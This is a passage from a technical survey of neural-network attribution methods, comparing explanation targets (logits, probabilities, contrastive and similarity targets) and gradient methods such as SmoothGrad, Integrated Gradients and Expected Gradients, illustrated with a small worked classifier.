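The small classifier shows that this concern is sensible. Lowering x₂ from 1 to 0 raises the probability of A from 0.705 to 0.787, although A's own logit falls from 3 to 2. An image generator that followed the probability could therefore remove features typical of the class. Simonyan and colleagues also used the logit for their saliency maps, without arguing for it separately. The argument from image generation doesn't carry over well, because when we ask why a classifier chose A over B and C, a feature's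 effect on B and C is part of the answer.

Wang and Wang conclude from their experiments that heat maps of logits locate objects better than heat maps of probabilities, which show more of what separates the classes. They recommend choosing between the two based on the purpose of the explanation.

The advantage is less clear when a photograph contains objects from several classes. In one of Cai's examples, a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM highlighted both animals when the target was the logit of "tiger cat", but only the cat when the target was the probability. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports a similar problem with layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" in a picture of both animals.

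Logits pose a further difficulty for methods that divide up the value of a target, because that value includes an arbitrary constant. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that the language model GPT-2 typically gives its target word a logit of about −100. Relevance scores that add up to −100 mainly explain this constant. The paper therefore subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, or uses the difference between two logits when the target word has a natural alternative.

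### Comparing one class with others

A contrastive target measures support for one outcome relative to another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the underlying question as "Why P, rather than Q?" The simplest contrastive target for a classifier is the difference between two logits. For A and B this is

γ(x) = z_A − z_B = 2x₁ − x₂

and its gradient is (2, −1). Anything added to both logits cancels, so the shift that turned A's logit gradient into (0, 4) leaves these scores unchanged. The difference also equals log(p_A / p_B), and any target that we can calculate from the probabilities alone is immune to the shift.

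Leino and colleagues used the difference between two probabilities to compare "sports car" with "convertible". For A and B, the gradient of this difference would be (0.782, −0.359), whereas the gradient of the logit difference z_A − z_B is (2, −1) at every input. The directions differ because the probability difference also depends on C, and unlike the logit difference, it saturates.

With more than two classes, we have to decide which other classes to contrast with the chosen class and how much weight to give each. Wang and Wang compare three schemes, each of which subtracts an average of those classes' gradients from the gradient of the chosen class.

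| Scheme | Weights for B and C | Scores for A at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Max contrast (strongest rival only) | 1 and 0 | (2, −1) |
| Mean contrast (all rivals equally) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, 0) |
| Weighted contrast (rivals by probability) | 0.881 and 0.119 | (2, −0.762) |

The shift doesn't affect any of the three, because the weights add up to one. Max contrast gives no information about the third most probable class. With hundreds of classes, mean contrast includes many that were never likely predictions, and Wang and Wang found that mean contrast's heat maps looked almost the same as those for the logit alone.

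They propose the weighted version and prove that it is proportional to the gradient of the probability. It equals the gradient of the log-odds, so its scores are the (2, −0.762) found earlier for the log-odds of A. Multiplying these scores by p(1 − p) gives the gradient of the probability. Weighted contrast therefore has the same direction as the probability gradient but doesn't shrink when the model is confident.

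#### Testing the contrasts

Wang and Wang's first experiment used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and nine image classifiers. For each image, they calculated the gradients of the target class's logit and of the three contrasts. They then changed every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction of its score's sign. The changes based on weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the classifier's accuracy the most. Changes in the logit did not match changes in the probability or the accuracy.

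The same thing happens in the small classifier. With steps of 0.01, following the logit's gradient means raising both features, while following weighted contrast means raising x₁ and lowering x₂. The first change raises A's logit by 0.03 and its probability by 0.0026. The second raises the logit by only 0.01 but the probability by 0.0057.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and got similar results after correcting an equation and learning that the limit on pixel changes had been three times the published figure. They also object that the result is unsurprising, because the gradient of a probability shows how to raise that probability and so should beat the gradient of a logit when the probability is the measure of success. They are right, so the experiment shows that the targets differ, but not that one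 explains the classifier better.

The second experiment is more informative because it makes large changes to the image. Wang and Wang used Grad-CAM and a related method on five datasets of similar-looking classes, such as species of birds and models of aircraft. They chose images for which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions with positive scores for a class, or only those with negative scores, and blurred or blanked out the rest. They then measured the class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. The results for birds, using Grad-CAM and blurring, were as follows:

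| Class explained | Regions kept | Share before | Share after, logit map | Share after, weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | positive | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| Most probable | negative | 0.710 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Second most probable | positive | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Second most probable | negative | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.137 |

In the last row, keeping only the regions that the logit map marked as evidence against the second class raised that class's share from 0.290 to 0.418, when it should have fallen. Much of what the logit map shows is evidence for birds in general, which does little to separate two similar species. With the weighted map, the share fell to 0.137. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern: the share rose from 0.288 to 0.402 with the logit map and fell to 0.199 with the weighted map.

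The advantage largely disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues used images whose second class had a probability below 0.1. The most probable class started with an average share of 0.985 in these images. Keeping the positive regions left it at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map. Keeping the negative regions reduced it to 0.442 with the logit map and 0.351 with the weighted map. They suggest that the remaining classes are about equally improbable in such images, so their maps tend to cancel when averaged.

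However, the two kinds of explanation can disagree even when the classifier is confident. At (5, 5), the small classifier gives A a probability above 99%, but the logit explanation is (2, 1) and the weighted contrast is (2, −1). B is far more probable than C, so B's gradient dominates the average and nothing cancels it.

#### Combining a logit with a probability

Cai proposes a target that adds the logit to the log-probability, under the name ReST:

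γ(x) = z_c + log p_c

The first term is meant to keep the heat map from fading when the model is confident, and the second to keep it on the chosen class. In Cai's examples, Grad-CAM with this target highlighted the tiger cat but not the boxer, and also located the axolotl.

Like the logit, ReST has the weakness of depending on the arbitrary part of the logits. At (1, 1) its gradient is (2.589, 0.776), so x₂ gets a positive score for A even though increasing x₂ lowers A's probability. The shift changes the gradient to (0.589, 3.776) without changing the classifier's predictions. For very confident predictions, the second term contributes almost nothing, so the scores are close to those for the logit alone. The log-odds would also avoid fading, but without this dependence.

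#### Which target did a study explain?

It is often hard to tell which of these targets a published explanation used. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers written in PyTorch usually leave out the softmax step, so libraries such as Captum often explain logits even with methods designed for probabilities. Researchers also describe Integrated Gradients differently. GAUGE cites it as a method that works before softmax, whereas Lerma and Lucas say it has to use probabilities for its scores to be independent of how the network is built.

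*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes pointwise explanations, which highlight evidence for a class without considering alternatives, from contrastive ones. The kind of explanation depends on the target rather than the method, so Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which the paper lists as pointwise, can produce both. The gradient of a probability, for example, compares the class with all the others.

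Mixing targets also makes comparisons between methods harder to interpret. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of output as a confounding factor and look for a consistent setup before ranking methods. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) relates attributions for words in a story to brain activity. It used the next word's logit for three gradient methods and the word's probability for Erasure, a removal method. If Erasure matched brain activity better or worse than the gradient methods, the difference could come from the target as easily as from the method.

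## Gradient methods that evaluate the target away from the explicand

Explaining the log-odds instead of a probability avoids the flat parts of softmax, but units inside the network can be flat as well. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one feature and one ReLU:

γ(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1. At the explicand x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Vanilla Gradients gives the only feature a score of zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Replacing γ with its logarithm or its square also gives a score of zero, because the chain rule multiplies by the slope of γ, which is zero there.

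They propose a requirement, called sensitivity, that rules out this result. If the explicand and a baseline differ in a single feature and the target has different values at the two points, that feature must get a nonzero score. To meet this requirement, a method must evaluate the target away from the explicand, because near x = 2 this target is identical to one that equals 1 everywhere, for which a score of zero is correct.

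| Method | Where it takes the gradient | Extra arguments | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | at the explicand | none | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | at the explicand | none, but it implies a baseline of zero | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | at random points around the explicand | noise scale | about 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | along a line from a baseline to the explicand | baseline, path | 20 to 300 |
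| Expected Gradients, or GradientSHAP | at random points on lines from many baselines | distribution of baselines | 1 per random point |

### Gradient × Input

Gradient × Input multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its feature:

φ_k(γ, x^e) = x_k^e · ∂γ/∂x_k(x^e)

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero. Following the tangent at the explicand back to the all-zero input gives

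γ(0) ≈ γ(x^e) − Σ_k x_k^e · ∂γ/∂x_k(x^e)

The scores therefore add up to an estimate of γ(x^e) − γ(0). The estimate is exact for a linear target.

In the running example both features equal 1, so the scores for the probability of A are the same as for Vanilla Gradients, (0.416, −0.158). They add up to 0.257, while the true difference is 0.372. At (5, 5), where softmax is nearly flat, the scores are (0.067, −0.033), which add up to about 0.033, while the true difference is 0.660. In the network with one ReLU, the score is 2 × 0 = 0. The method thus refers to a baseline without evaluating the target there, and saturation affects it as much as it affects the plain gradient.

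Multiplying the derivative by the input removes the dependence on units. Recording x₁ in hundredths makes its value a hundred times larger and the derivative a hundred times smaller, so the score stays at 0.416.

Multiplication also gives a score of zero to every feature whose value is zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if 0 encodes black, the heat map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. They add that the product can look sharper than the gradient because an edge between black and white in the photograph can appear in the heat map even if the gradients have none.

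Shrikumar and colleagues prove that Gradient × Input equals layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, provided that each unit's added constant receives its share of the relevance. This form of LRP gives (2, −1) for both versions of the function compared earlier, so it does not depend on how the network is built. But the constant −0.5 in that function receives part of the total, so the features' scores no longer add up to the output.

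### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random points near the explicand:

φ(γ, x^e; σ) = E[∇γ(x^e + ε)], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to each feature. In practice, a program averages the gradients computed at n noisy copies of the input. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually gave the clearest maps for the image classifier Inception v3, and that the maps changed little as n rose above 50.

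They were motivated by the speckled look of gradient maps. They moved a photograph gradually towards a copy with a tiny amount of added noise and plotted the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the two photographs looked identical and the classifier labelled every image on the way correctly. They suggest that much of the speckle comes from such small-scale variation, which reveals little about what the network uses.

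For the earlier target ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), the gradient is (2, −1) at (0.76, 1) but (0, 0) at (0.74, 1). With σ = 0.1, the gradient is (2, −1) at about 54% of the noisy copies of the first point and about 46% of the copies of the second, and (0, 0) at the rest. SmoothGrad therefore gives the two nearby points similar attributions, (1.07, −0.54) and (0.93, −0.46).

Sarpong and Commey give this average an exact meaning. Under mild conditions, the average gradient of γ equals the gradient of the average of γ:

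E[∇γ(x^e + ε)] = ∇γ_σ(x^e), where γ_σ(x) = E[γ(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad is therefore Vanilla Gradients applied to a blurred target. It is linear and implementation invariant for the same reasons as the plain gradient, and it also fails to satisfy completeness. This equivalence holds only when the gradients are averaged with their signs, and many programs average their absolute values instead.

The blurred target also leaves SmoothGrad open to criticism. If a network's output changes erratically from one pixel value to the next, a speckled map is accurate, and SmoothGrad describes a smoother function than the one that made the prediction. Smilkov and colleagues concede that they can't tell in advance whether the noise reflects something true about the network. They judged the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images, which shows that people find the smoothed maps more coherent but doesn't show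 that the maps are more accurate.

SmoothGrad removes saturation only if the noise reaches the sloping part of the target. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with σ = 0.4 (20% of the range from 0 to 2), a noisy copy falls below 1 less than 1% of the time, so the score is about 0.006. A much larger σ would raise the score, but it would average over inputs that have little to do with the explicand.

Noise can also push features outside their valid range. If the lowest possible brightness is 0, half of a black pixel's noisy values are negative, and the training data contains no such values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error the "inherent noise" of SmoothGrad. In its experiment, almost every map contained inherent noise, in a proportion of up to 12.62%.

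### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline x^b to the explicand and averages the gradient along it:

φ_k(γ, x^e; x^b) = (x_k^e − x_k^b) ∫₀¹ ∂γ/∂x_k(x^b + α(x^e − x^b)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explicand. In the network with one ReLU, the output has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and a slope of 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the total rise in the output.

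The method is complete for any target that is smooth enough to integrate. To see why, let g(α) be the value of γ at the point α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ_k (x_k^e − x_k^b) · ∂γ/∂x_k(x^b + α(x^e − x^b))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the scores sum to g(1) − g(0), which is γ(x^e) − γ(x^b).

For the probability of A at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are about (0.474, −0.102), which add up to 0.372 as they should. At (5, 5) they are about (1.01, −0.35), compared with (0.067, −0.033) for Gradient × Input. A single score can exceed 1 even though the target is a probability, because only the total has to lie within the range of the target's changes.

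Completeness prevents the total attribution from vanishing, but a feature that matters can still get zero. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), x₂ got zero attribution even though setting it to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. With a baseline of zero and m = 1, the only point is the explicand, and the formula becomes Gradient × Input. By completeness, the scores should add up to γ(x^e) − γ(x^b), so the program can check their total and add steps if it is too far off. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. In the running example, four steps give a total of 0.347, about 7% too low, and 20 steps give 0.367.

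Scores that add up also let users compare groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, several atoms in one molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design, which treated atoms of the same type alike if they had the same kinds of bonds.

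### Keeping the class fixed along the path

Vanilla Gradients gives the same attributions whether the target is the probability of the explicand's predicted class or the highest class probability at each input. Integrated Gradients can give very different attributions for these two targets, because the line from the baseline to the explicand may cross a region where the model predicts another class.

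With (0, 1) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the explicand, only x₁ changes along the line between them, so x₂ scores zero and x₁ receives the whole difference. The classifier predicts B at the baseline and A at the explicand, and it switches at the halfway point, (0.5, 1), where the two classes tie.

| Part of the path | Fixed target (probability of A) | Moving target (highest probability) |
|---|---|---|
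| (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) | 0.245 → 0.468, a rise of 0.224 | 0.665 → 0.468, a fall of 0.197 |
| (0.5, 1) to (1, 1) | 0.468 → 0.705, a rise of 0.237 | 0.468 → 0.705, a rise of 0.237 |
| Score of x₁ | 0.461 | 0.040 |

On the first half of the line, raising x₁ makes B less likely, so with the moving target x₁ gets a negative contribution. On the second half, raising x₁ makes A more likely, so the contribution is positive. The two nearly cancel, and x₁ gets a score of 0.040 even though it is the feature that changed the prediction.

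Checking the total doesn't reveal this mistake. The score of 0.040 equals the difference between the moving target's values at the two ends, so the method is complete for both targets. A test with the all-zero baseline wouldn't reveal it either, because A is ahead everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) except at the starting point, so both targets give (0.474, −0.102).

Descriptions of experiments can leave the target ambiguous. In their image experiments, Sundararajan and colleagues took gradients "for the output of the highest-scoring class", a phrase that fits either target.

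SmoothGrad has the same problem near a decision boundary. At (0.51, 1), noise with σ = 0.1 puts slightly more than half of the copies on A's side and the rest on B's. With the moving target, the gradients from the two sides mostly cancel, whereas with the target fixed at A, x₁ has a score of about 0.5.

### Choosing the baseline

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the explicand and a baseline, so different baselines pose different questions. These are the scores for the probability of A at (1, 1):

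| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.474 | −0.102 | 0.372 |
| (0, 1) | 0.461 | 0 | 0.461 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.082 | −0.082 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0.437 | 0.437 |

x₂ counts against A when the comparison is with x₂ = 0 and in favour of A when it is with x₂ = 3. There is no contradiction. Raising x₂ makes A less likely, so a value of 1 is worse for A than 0 and better than 3.

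For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline, since it contains no objects. They warn that a near-zero score isn't enough to make a baseline suitable. A photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that the network scores it zero for "elephant", but the attributions would then partly reflect those alterations. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros. No real sentence has this form, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words numbers close to zero.

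With a black baseline, black pixels in the explicand get no credit because x_k^e − x_k^b is zero, as in the black ball example. A grey or blurred baseline moves the problem to the pixels that match it. The baseline also matters when testing the scores by deleting features. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that replacing deleted features with values other than the method's own baseline can bias the result.

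#### Shifting the inputs

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, which compares the two digit-recognition networks mentioned earlier, shows how a baseline convention can go wrong. For the second network, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. If a unit in that layer computes w·x + b and every input shifts by m, changing the constant to b − w·m keeps the unit's value the same. The predictions therefore don't change, and Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues argue that the attributions shouldn't either. They call this requirement input invariance.

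Plain gradients passed this test, but Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline failed it. Both methods also fail on the small classifier if we again record x₁ as its difference from 1, because the all-zero baseline then corresponds to the original input (1, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (0, −0.082) instead of (0.474, −0.102), and Gradient × Input gives (0, −0.158) instead of (0.416, −0.158).

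A black image worked better as a baseline for the digits. Kindermans and colleagues defined it as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, so it shifted from 0 to −1 with the data. But it failed when they added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a single number. No single pixel value can reproduce the pattern, so the pattern appeared in the attributions. They also designed a shift from a drawing of a cat to make a digit's attribution show the cat. SmoothGrad had the same result on these tests as the method it averaged.

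These failures come from the rule for finding the baseline, not from the integral. If we add the checkered pattern to the baseline as well as the images, the scores stay the same, because the differences x^e − x^b and the gradients along the line don't change. In the digit experiment, the two explanations used different reference images, because a baseline of zero meant black for the first network and white for the second. The warning still matters in practice, because users often accept zero as a default without asking what it represents. Kindermans and colleagues add that a misleading baseline is harder to notice in audio or text, where people can't inspect the result by eye.

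### Why a straight line?

The path is another extra argument. Let r(α) be any smooth route from x^b at α = 0 to x^e at α = 1. The corresponding path method is

φ_k(γ, x^e; r) = ∫₀¹ ∂γ/∂x_k(r(α)) · r_k′(α) dα

Every path method is complete by the same argument as before, but the division among the features depends on the path. The two orders behind the earlier Shapley values are paths through (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give scores of (0.454, −0.082) and (0.461, −0.089) respectively. The straight line gives (0.474, −0.102), which is not between them.

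Other methods adapt the path to the model or the data. Sarpong and Commey describe Guided Integrated Gradients, which uses the gradients to choose a path that avoids saturated regions. Blur Integrated Gradients starts with a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. One reason to avoid a straight line from a black image is that it passes through inputs unlike any in the network's training data, where the gradients may be erratic.

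Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with a two-step uniqueness argument. First, they claimed that only path methods combine completeness, linearity and implementation invariance with a score of zero for features the function ignores (dummy features). Second, they claimed that only the straight line treats symmetric features alike. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) examines these claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that counterexamples to both steps have since been found.

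The second step has a gap because symmetry constrains a method only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value, as between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A method could use a straight line in those cases and a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 3) and still satisfy symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when we convert a feature to other units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, in the explicand, the baseline and the model together. Dividing x₂ by 3 turns the route to (1, 3) into a route to (1, 1), so the original route must be straight too. The same property keeps the scores unchanged when the baseline shifts along with the data.

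For the first step, they add a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores if the target never falls as features move from their baseline values to their values in the explicand. The only methods that satisfy this condition along with completeness, linearity and zero scores for dummy features are path methods, and weighted averages of them, that use paths on which no feature reverses direction. Shapley values are one such average, so further axioms are needed to single out Integrated Gradients.

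Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the target depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For γ = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the total to divide is 64. Integrated Gradients gives 16 and 48, in the ratio 1 to 3, while Shapley values give 19 and 45. Proportionality is natural for investors who put 1 and 3 dollars into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for a machine-learning model, whose features may not be amounts of the same thing.

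They also show that, for targets with convergent Taylor series, Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets two requirements. The first is that, with a baseline of zero, the method divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x₁³x₂ at (1, 1), this gives x₁ three quarters of the credit, whereas Shapley values give each feature half. The second is that the scores of a function are the limit of the scores of its Taylor approximations.

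ReLU networks don't have such series at their corners. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients for a ReLU network is the limit of its scores for smoothed versions of the network, as long as no segment of the line runs along the corners. This condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 1). Every point on the line is a tie, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it and Integrated Gradients is undefined.

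Of these characterisations, only the one based on symmetry is limited to path methods. The others consider any method that takes an explicand, a baseline and a function, and the straight line follows from the axioms. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate when they say that each characterisation fixes both the class of methods and the path in advance. All the characterisations take the baseline and the target as given, so they don't help choose between the rows of the baseline table. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method, and suggest using the less common axioms to decide when Integrated Gradients is appropriate.

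### Expected Gradients and GradientSHAP

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replace the single baseline with a distribution D, usually the training data. Their method, Expected Gradients, is the average of Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from D:

φ_k(γ, x^e; D) = E[(x_k^e − x_k^b) · ∂γ/∂x_k(x^b + α(x^e − x^b))], with x^b ~ D and α uniform between 0 and 1

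Calculating a separate integral for every baseline would take a lot of computation. The formula avoids this by treating the position α as random too, so a program can draw one baseline and one position, compute one gradient and repeat. Erion and colleagues used 100 such draws for the heat maps they show. The average approaches the correct scores as the number of draws grows, but a small sample gives noisy scores, and their total will not exactly match the difference between the model's output for the explicand and its average output over the baselines.

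Suppose again that half the inputs in the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the explicand (1, 1), the first baseline gives (0.474, −0.102) and the second gives zeros, because it is the explicand. Expected Gradients averages these to get (0.237, −0.051). These scores add up to 0.186, which is the probability of A at the explicand, 0.705, minus its average over the data, 0.519. The method is complete with this average as the baseline value.

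A black pixel can now get credit, because most training images have a different brightness at that position, so x_k^e − x_k^b is usually not zero. However, the attributions now explain why the target is higher for the explicand than for typical data, rather than why it is higher than for a black image. They therefore depend on which data the user supplies, as they did for the removal rules that use data.

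The class has to stay fixed here as well. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, about 999 of every 1,000 baselines come from a different class than the explicand, so if the classifier is accurate, the line from a baseline to the explicand will nearly always cross a decision boundary. If the class changed along the line, the total would reflect the model's confidence in this prediction relative to its average confidence in all its predictions.

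Erion and colleagues designed the sampled version for use during training. They add a penalty to the loss that trains the model to avoid unwanted attributions, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. Integrated Gradients would need hundreds of extra gradient computations at each training step, whereas Expected Gradients needed only one random draw per step because the errors average out over many steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the penalty made the attribution maps smoother and the network more resistant to noise, but accuracy fell from 93% to 85%.

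GradientSHAP, in Sarpong and Commey's account, has the same formula. They describe it as an estimate of the expected Shapley value, which is not quite right. In the example with two kinds of input, averaging the Shapley values over the baselines gives (0.229, −0.043), while the formula gives (0.237, −0.051). More samples would not close the gap, because the straight line corresponds to a different rule, the Aumann–Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey explain that correspondence when they discuss Integrated Gradients. The two rules agree for some targets, including linear ones, but GradientSHAP may not give the Shapley values of a nonlinear network.

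## Targets for representations and generated text

A classifier's outputs are named classes, so a user can ask about the probability of one class, but many other networks return a long list of unnamed numbers. SimCLR, for example, learns from photographs without using labels, by making its outputs similar for two altered versions of the same photograph and dissimilar for different photographs. The output for an image is called its representation, and engineers use it as input to other programs, such as a simple classifier or a program that groups images.

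### Why one element is a poor target

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes an idealised medical model that outputs a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with treatment and without it. Either output is a sensible target, and their difference measures the effect of the treatment. But nobody knows what the 500th element of a representation means, so a heat map for that element would be hard to interpret.

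The elements can also change while the representation stays equally useful. If we treat the logits of A and B as a representation, the explicand (1, 1) has the representation (3, 2). Rotating every representation by a quarter turn changes this one to (−2, 3). The distances and angles between representations stay the same, and a linear classifier could use the rotated version just as well. But the gradient of the first element changes from (2, 1) to (0, −2), because that element was the logit of A and is now minus the logit of B.

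Some researchers train networks so that each element of the representation captures a separate property of the input, which they call disentanglement. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that stronger disentanglement did not seem to make the heat maps for single elements easier to interpret. Lin and colleagues also object that disentanglement requires changing how a network is trained, so it doesn't help with an existing one.

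Averaging the gradients of all the elements doesn't solve the problem. The result equals the gradient of the average element, which also depends on how the representation is rotated. In the example above, the quarter turn changes it from (1, 1.5) to (1, −0.5). *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) compares its own method with this average.

### Similarity to the explicand's own representation

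Crabbé and van der Schaar's target uses the whole representation. They start from the idea of adding up the attribution scores for all of a classifier's classes, with each class weighted by its probability at the explicand. In the running example, the weighted Vanilla Gradients scores for the three probabilities add up to about (0.196, −0.061), and class A contributes the most.

Explaining each of 1,000 classes separately would be slow. With a linear attribution method, one explanation of the weighted sum gives the same result:

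γ(x) = Σ_j f_j(x^e) f_j(x)

The weights are computed at the explicand and stay fixed as x varies. For a representation, f_j is the jth element instead of a probability, and the sum is the dot product of f(x) and f(x^e). Elements that are zero at the explicand contribute nothing to the sum, and elements that are large there get the most weight.

If the three logits serve as the representation, then f(x^e) is (3, 2, 0), and the target is

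γ(x) = 3(2x₁ + x₂) + 2(2x₂) = 6x₁ + 7x₂

Vanilla Gradients therefore returns (6, 7). The target's value at the explicand is 13, the squared length of the representation (3² + 2²). Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the scores from any linear and complete method sum to this squared length minus a baseline value. For instance, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also returns (6, 7), which sum to 13.

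Rotating all the representations together doesn't change the dot product. But adding −2x₁ + 3x₂ to every logit would change the scores from (6, 7) to (−8, 34), even though the predictions would stay the same. The logits are therefore a convenient example of a representation but a poor choice in practice.

RELAX uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two representations:

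s(x, x^e) = f(x)·f(x^e) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x^e)‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose it partly because earlier research suggests that most of a representation's meaning is in its direction. It has no settings to tune, and many networks that learn without labels also use it during training.

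Like RISE, RELAX scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image. A pixel's score is the average, over many random masks, of the similarity multiplied by the pixel's visibility, which runs from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error in a score below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their formula requires about 26,500 masks for that guarantee, and with 3,000 it guarantees only that the error is below about 0.03. *REPEAT* (2024) derives a new bound that reduces the number of masks needed.

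RELAX did better than the averaged gradients in the reported tests. With SimCLR and one set of photographs, the highest-scoring pixel was on an object in 68.7% of cases for RELAX and 59.9% for the averaged gradients. When 13 people each chose the best explanation for 10 images, RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes, a variant that removes uncertain scores got 29, and the averaged gradients got 9. However, the two methods differ in their target and in how they compute scores from it, so the results don't show which difference made RELAX do better.

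### Vanilla Gradients with a similarity target

Vanilla Gradients gives every feature a score of zero if the target is cosine similarity to the explicand. The similarity can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 at the explicand, where f(x^e) is compared with itself. The target is at its maximum there, so its gradient is zero if it exists, as with the L2X and REAL-X target.

| Target | Value at (1, 1) | Vanilla Gradients | Setting each feature to zero |
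|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with f(x^e) | 13 | (6, 7) | (6, 7) |
| Cosine similarity to f(x^e) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.132, 0.168) |

This result follows from the definitions, not from an experiment. Lin and colleagues say that gradient methods, including Vanilla Gradients, can explain similarity targets without modification. A program can run the calculation, but for this target the answer is zero for every image and every network. Rounding errors may leave tiny nonzero values, and a program that stretches each heat map to its full colour range could make them look like an explanation.

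Gradient × Input multiplies the same zeros by the feature values, so it fails too. SmoothGrad averages gradients from all sides of the peak, and these largely cancel. Integrated Gradients usually works because the similarity rises to 1 on the way from the baseline to the explicand. It fails for the small classifier with a baseline of (0, 0), because the representation gets longer on the way to (1, 1) without changing direction. The similarity therefore stays at 1, and both features score zero.

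The dot product avoids the zeros, but its gradient describes only the length of the representation. By the chain rule, the gradient at the explicand is

∇γ(x^e) = Σ_j f_j(x^e) ∇f_j(x^e) = ½ ∇‖f(x^e)‖²

In the running example, the squared length has a gradient of (12, 14), and half of this is (6, 7). The scores therefore show which small changes would make the representation longer, but not which would change its direction. This is a serious limitation for networks trained with cosine similarity, because their training ignores length. Removal methods don't have this limitation, because their changes are large enough for the direction to affect the dot product.

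### Comparing a corpus with a foil

COCOA, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, lets the user choose what to compare the explicand with. The user supplies a corpus, such as a set of dog photographs, and a foil, such as a set of cat photographs or random images. The target is

γ(x) = (average of s(x, c) over the corpus) − (average of s(x, v) over the foil)

Here, s is cosine similarity, c is an input from the corpus and v is an input from the foil. A feature gets a high score if it turns the representation towards the average direction of the corpus and away from that of the foil. The explicand doesn't have to belong to either set, so a user can ask which parts of a dog photograph make it resemble cats.

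As an example, let the corpus contain only (1, 0), with the representation (2, 0, 0), and let the foil contain only (−0.5, 1), with the representation (0, 2, 0). The explicand's similarity is 0.832 to the corpus and 0.555 to the foil, so the target is the difference, 0.277. Vanilla Gradients gives scores of about (0.427, −0.427). Raising x₁ makes the explicand more like the corpus, and raising x₂ makes it more like the foil. The scores sum to zero because raising both features equally from (1, 1) lengthens the representation without changing its direction.

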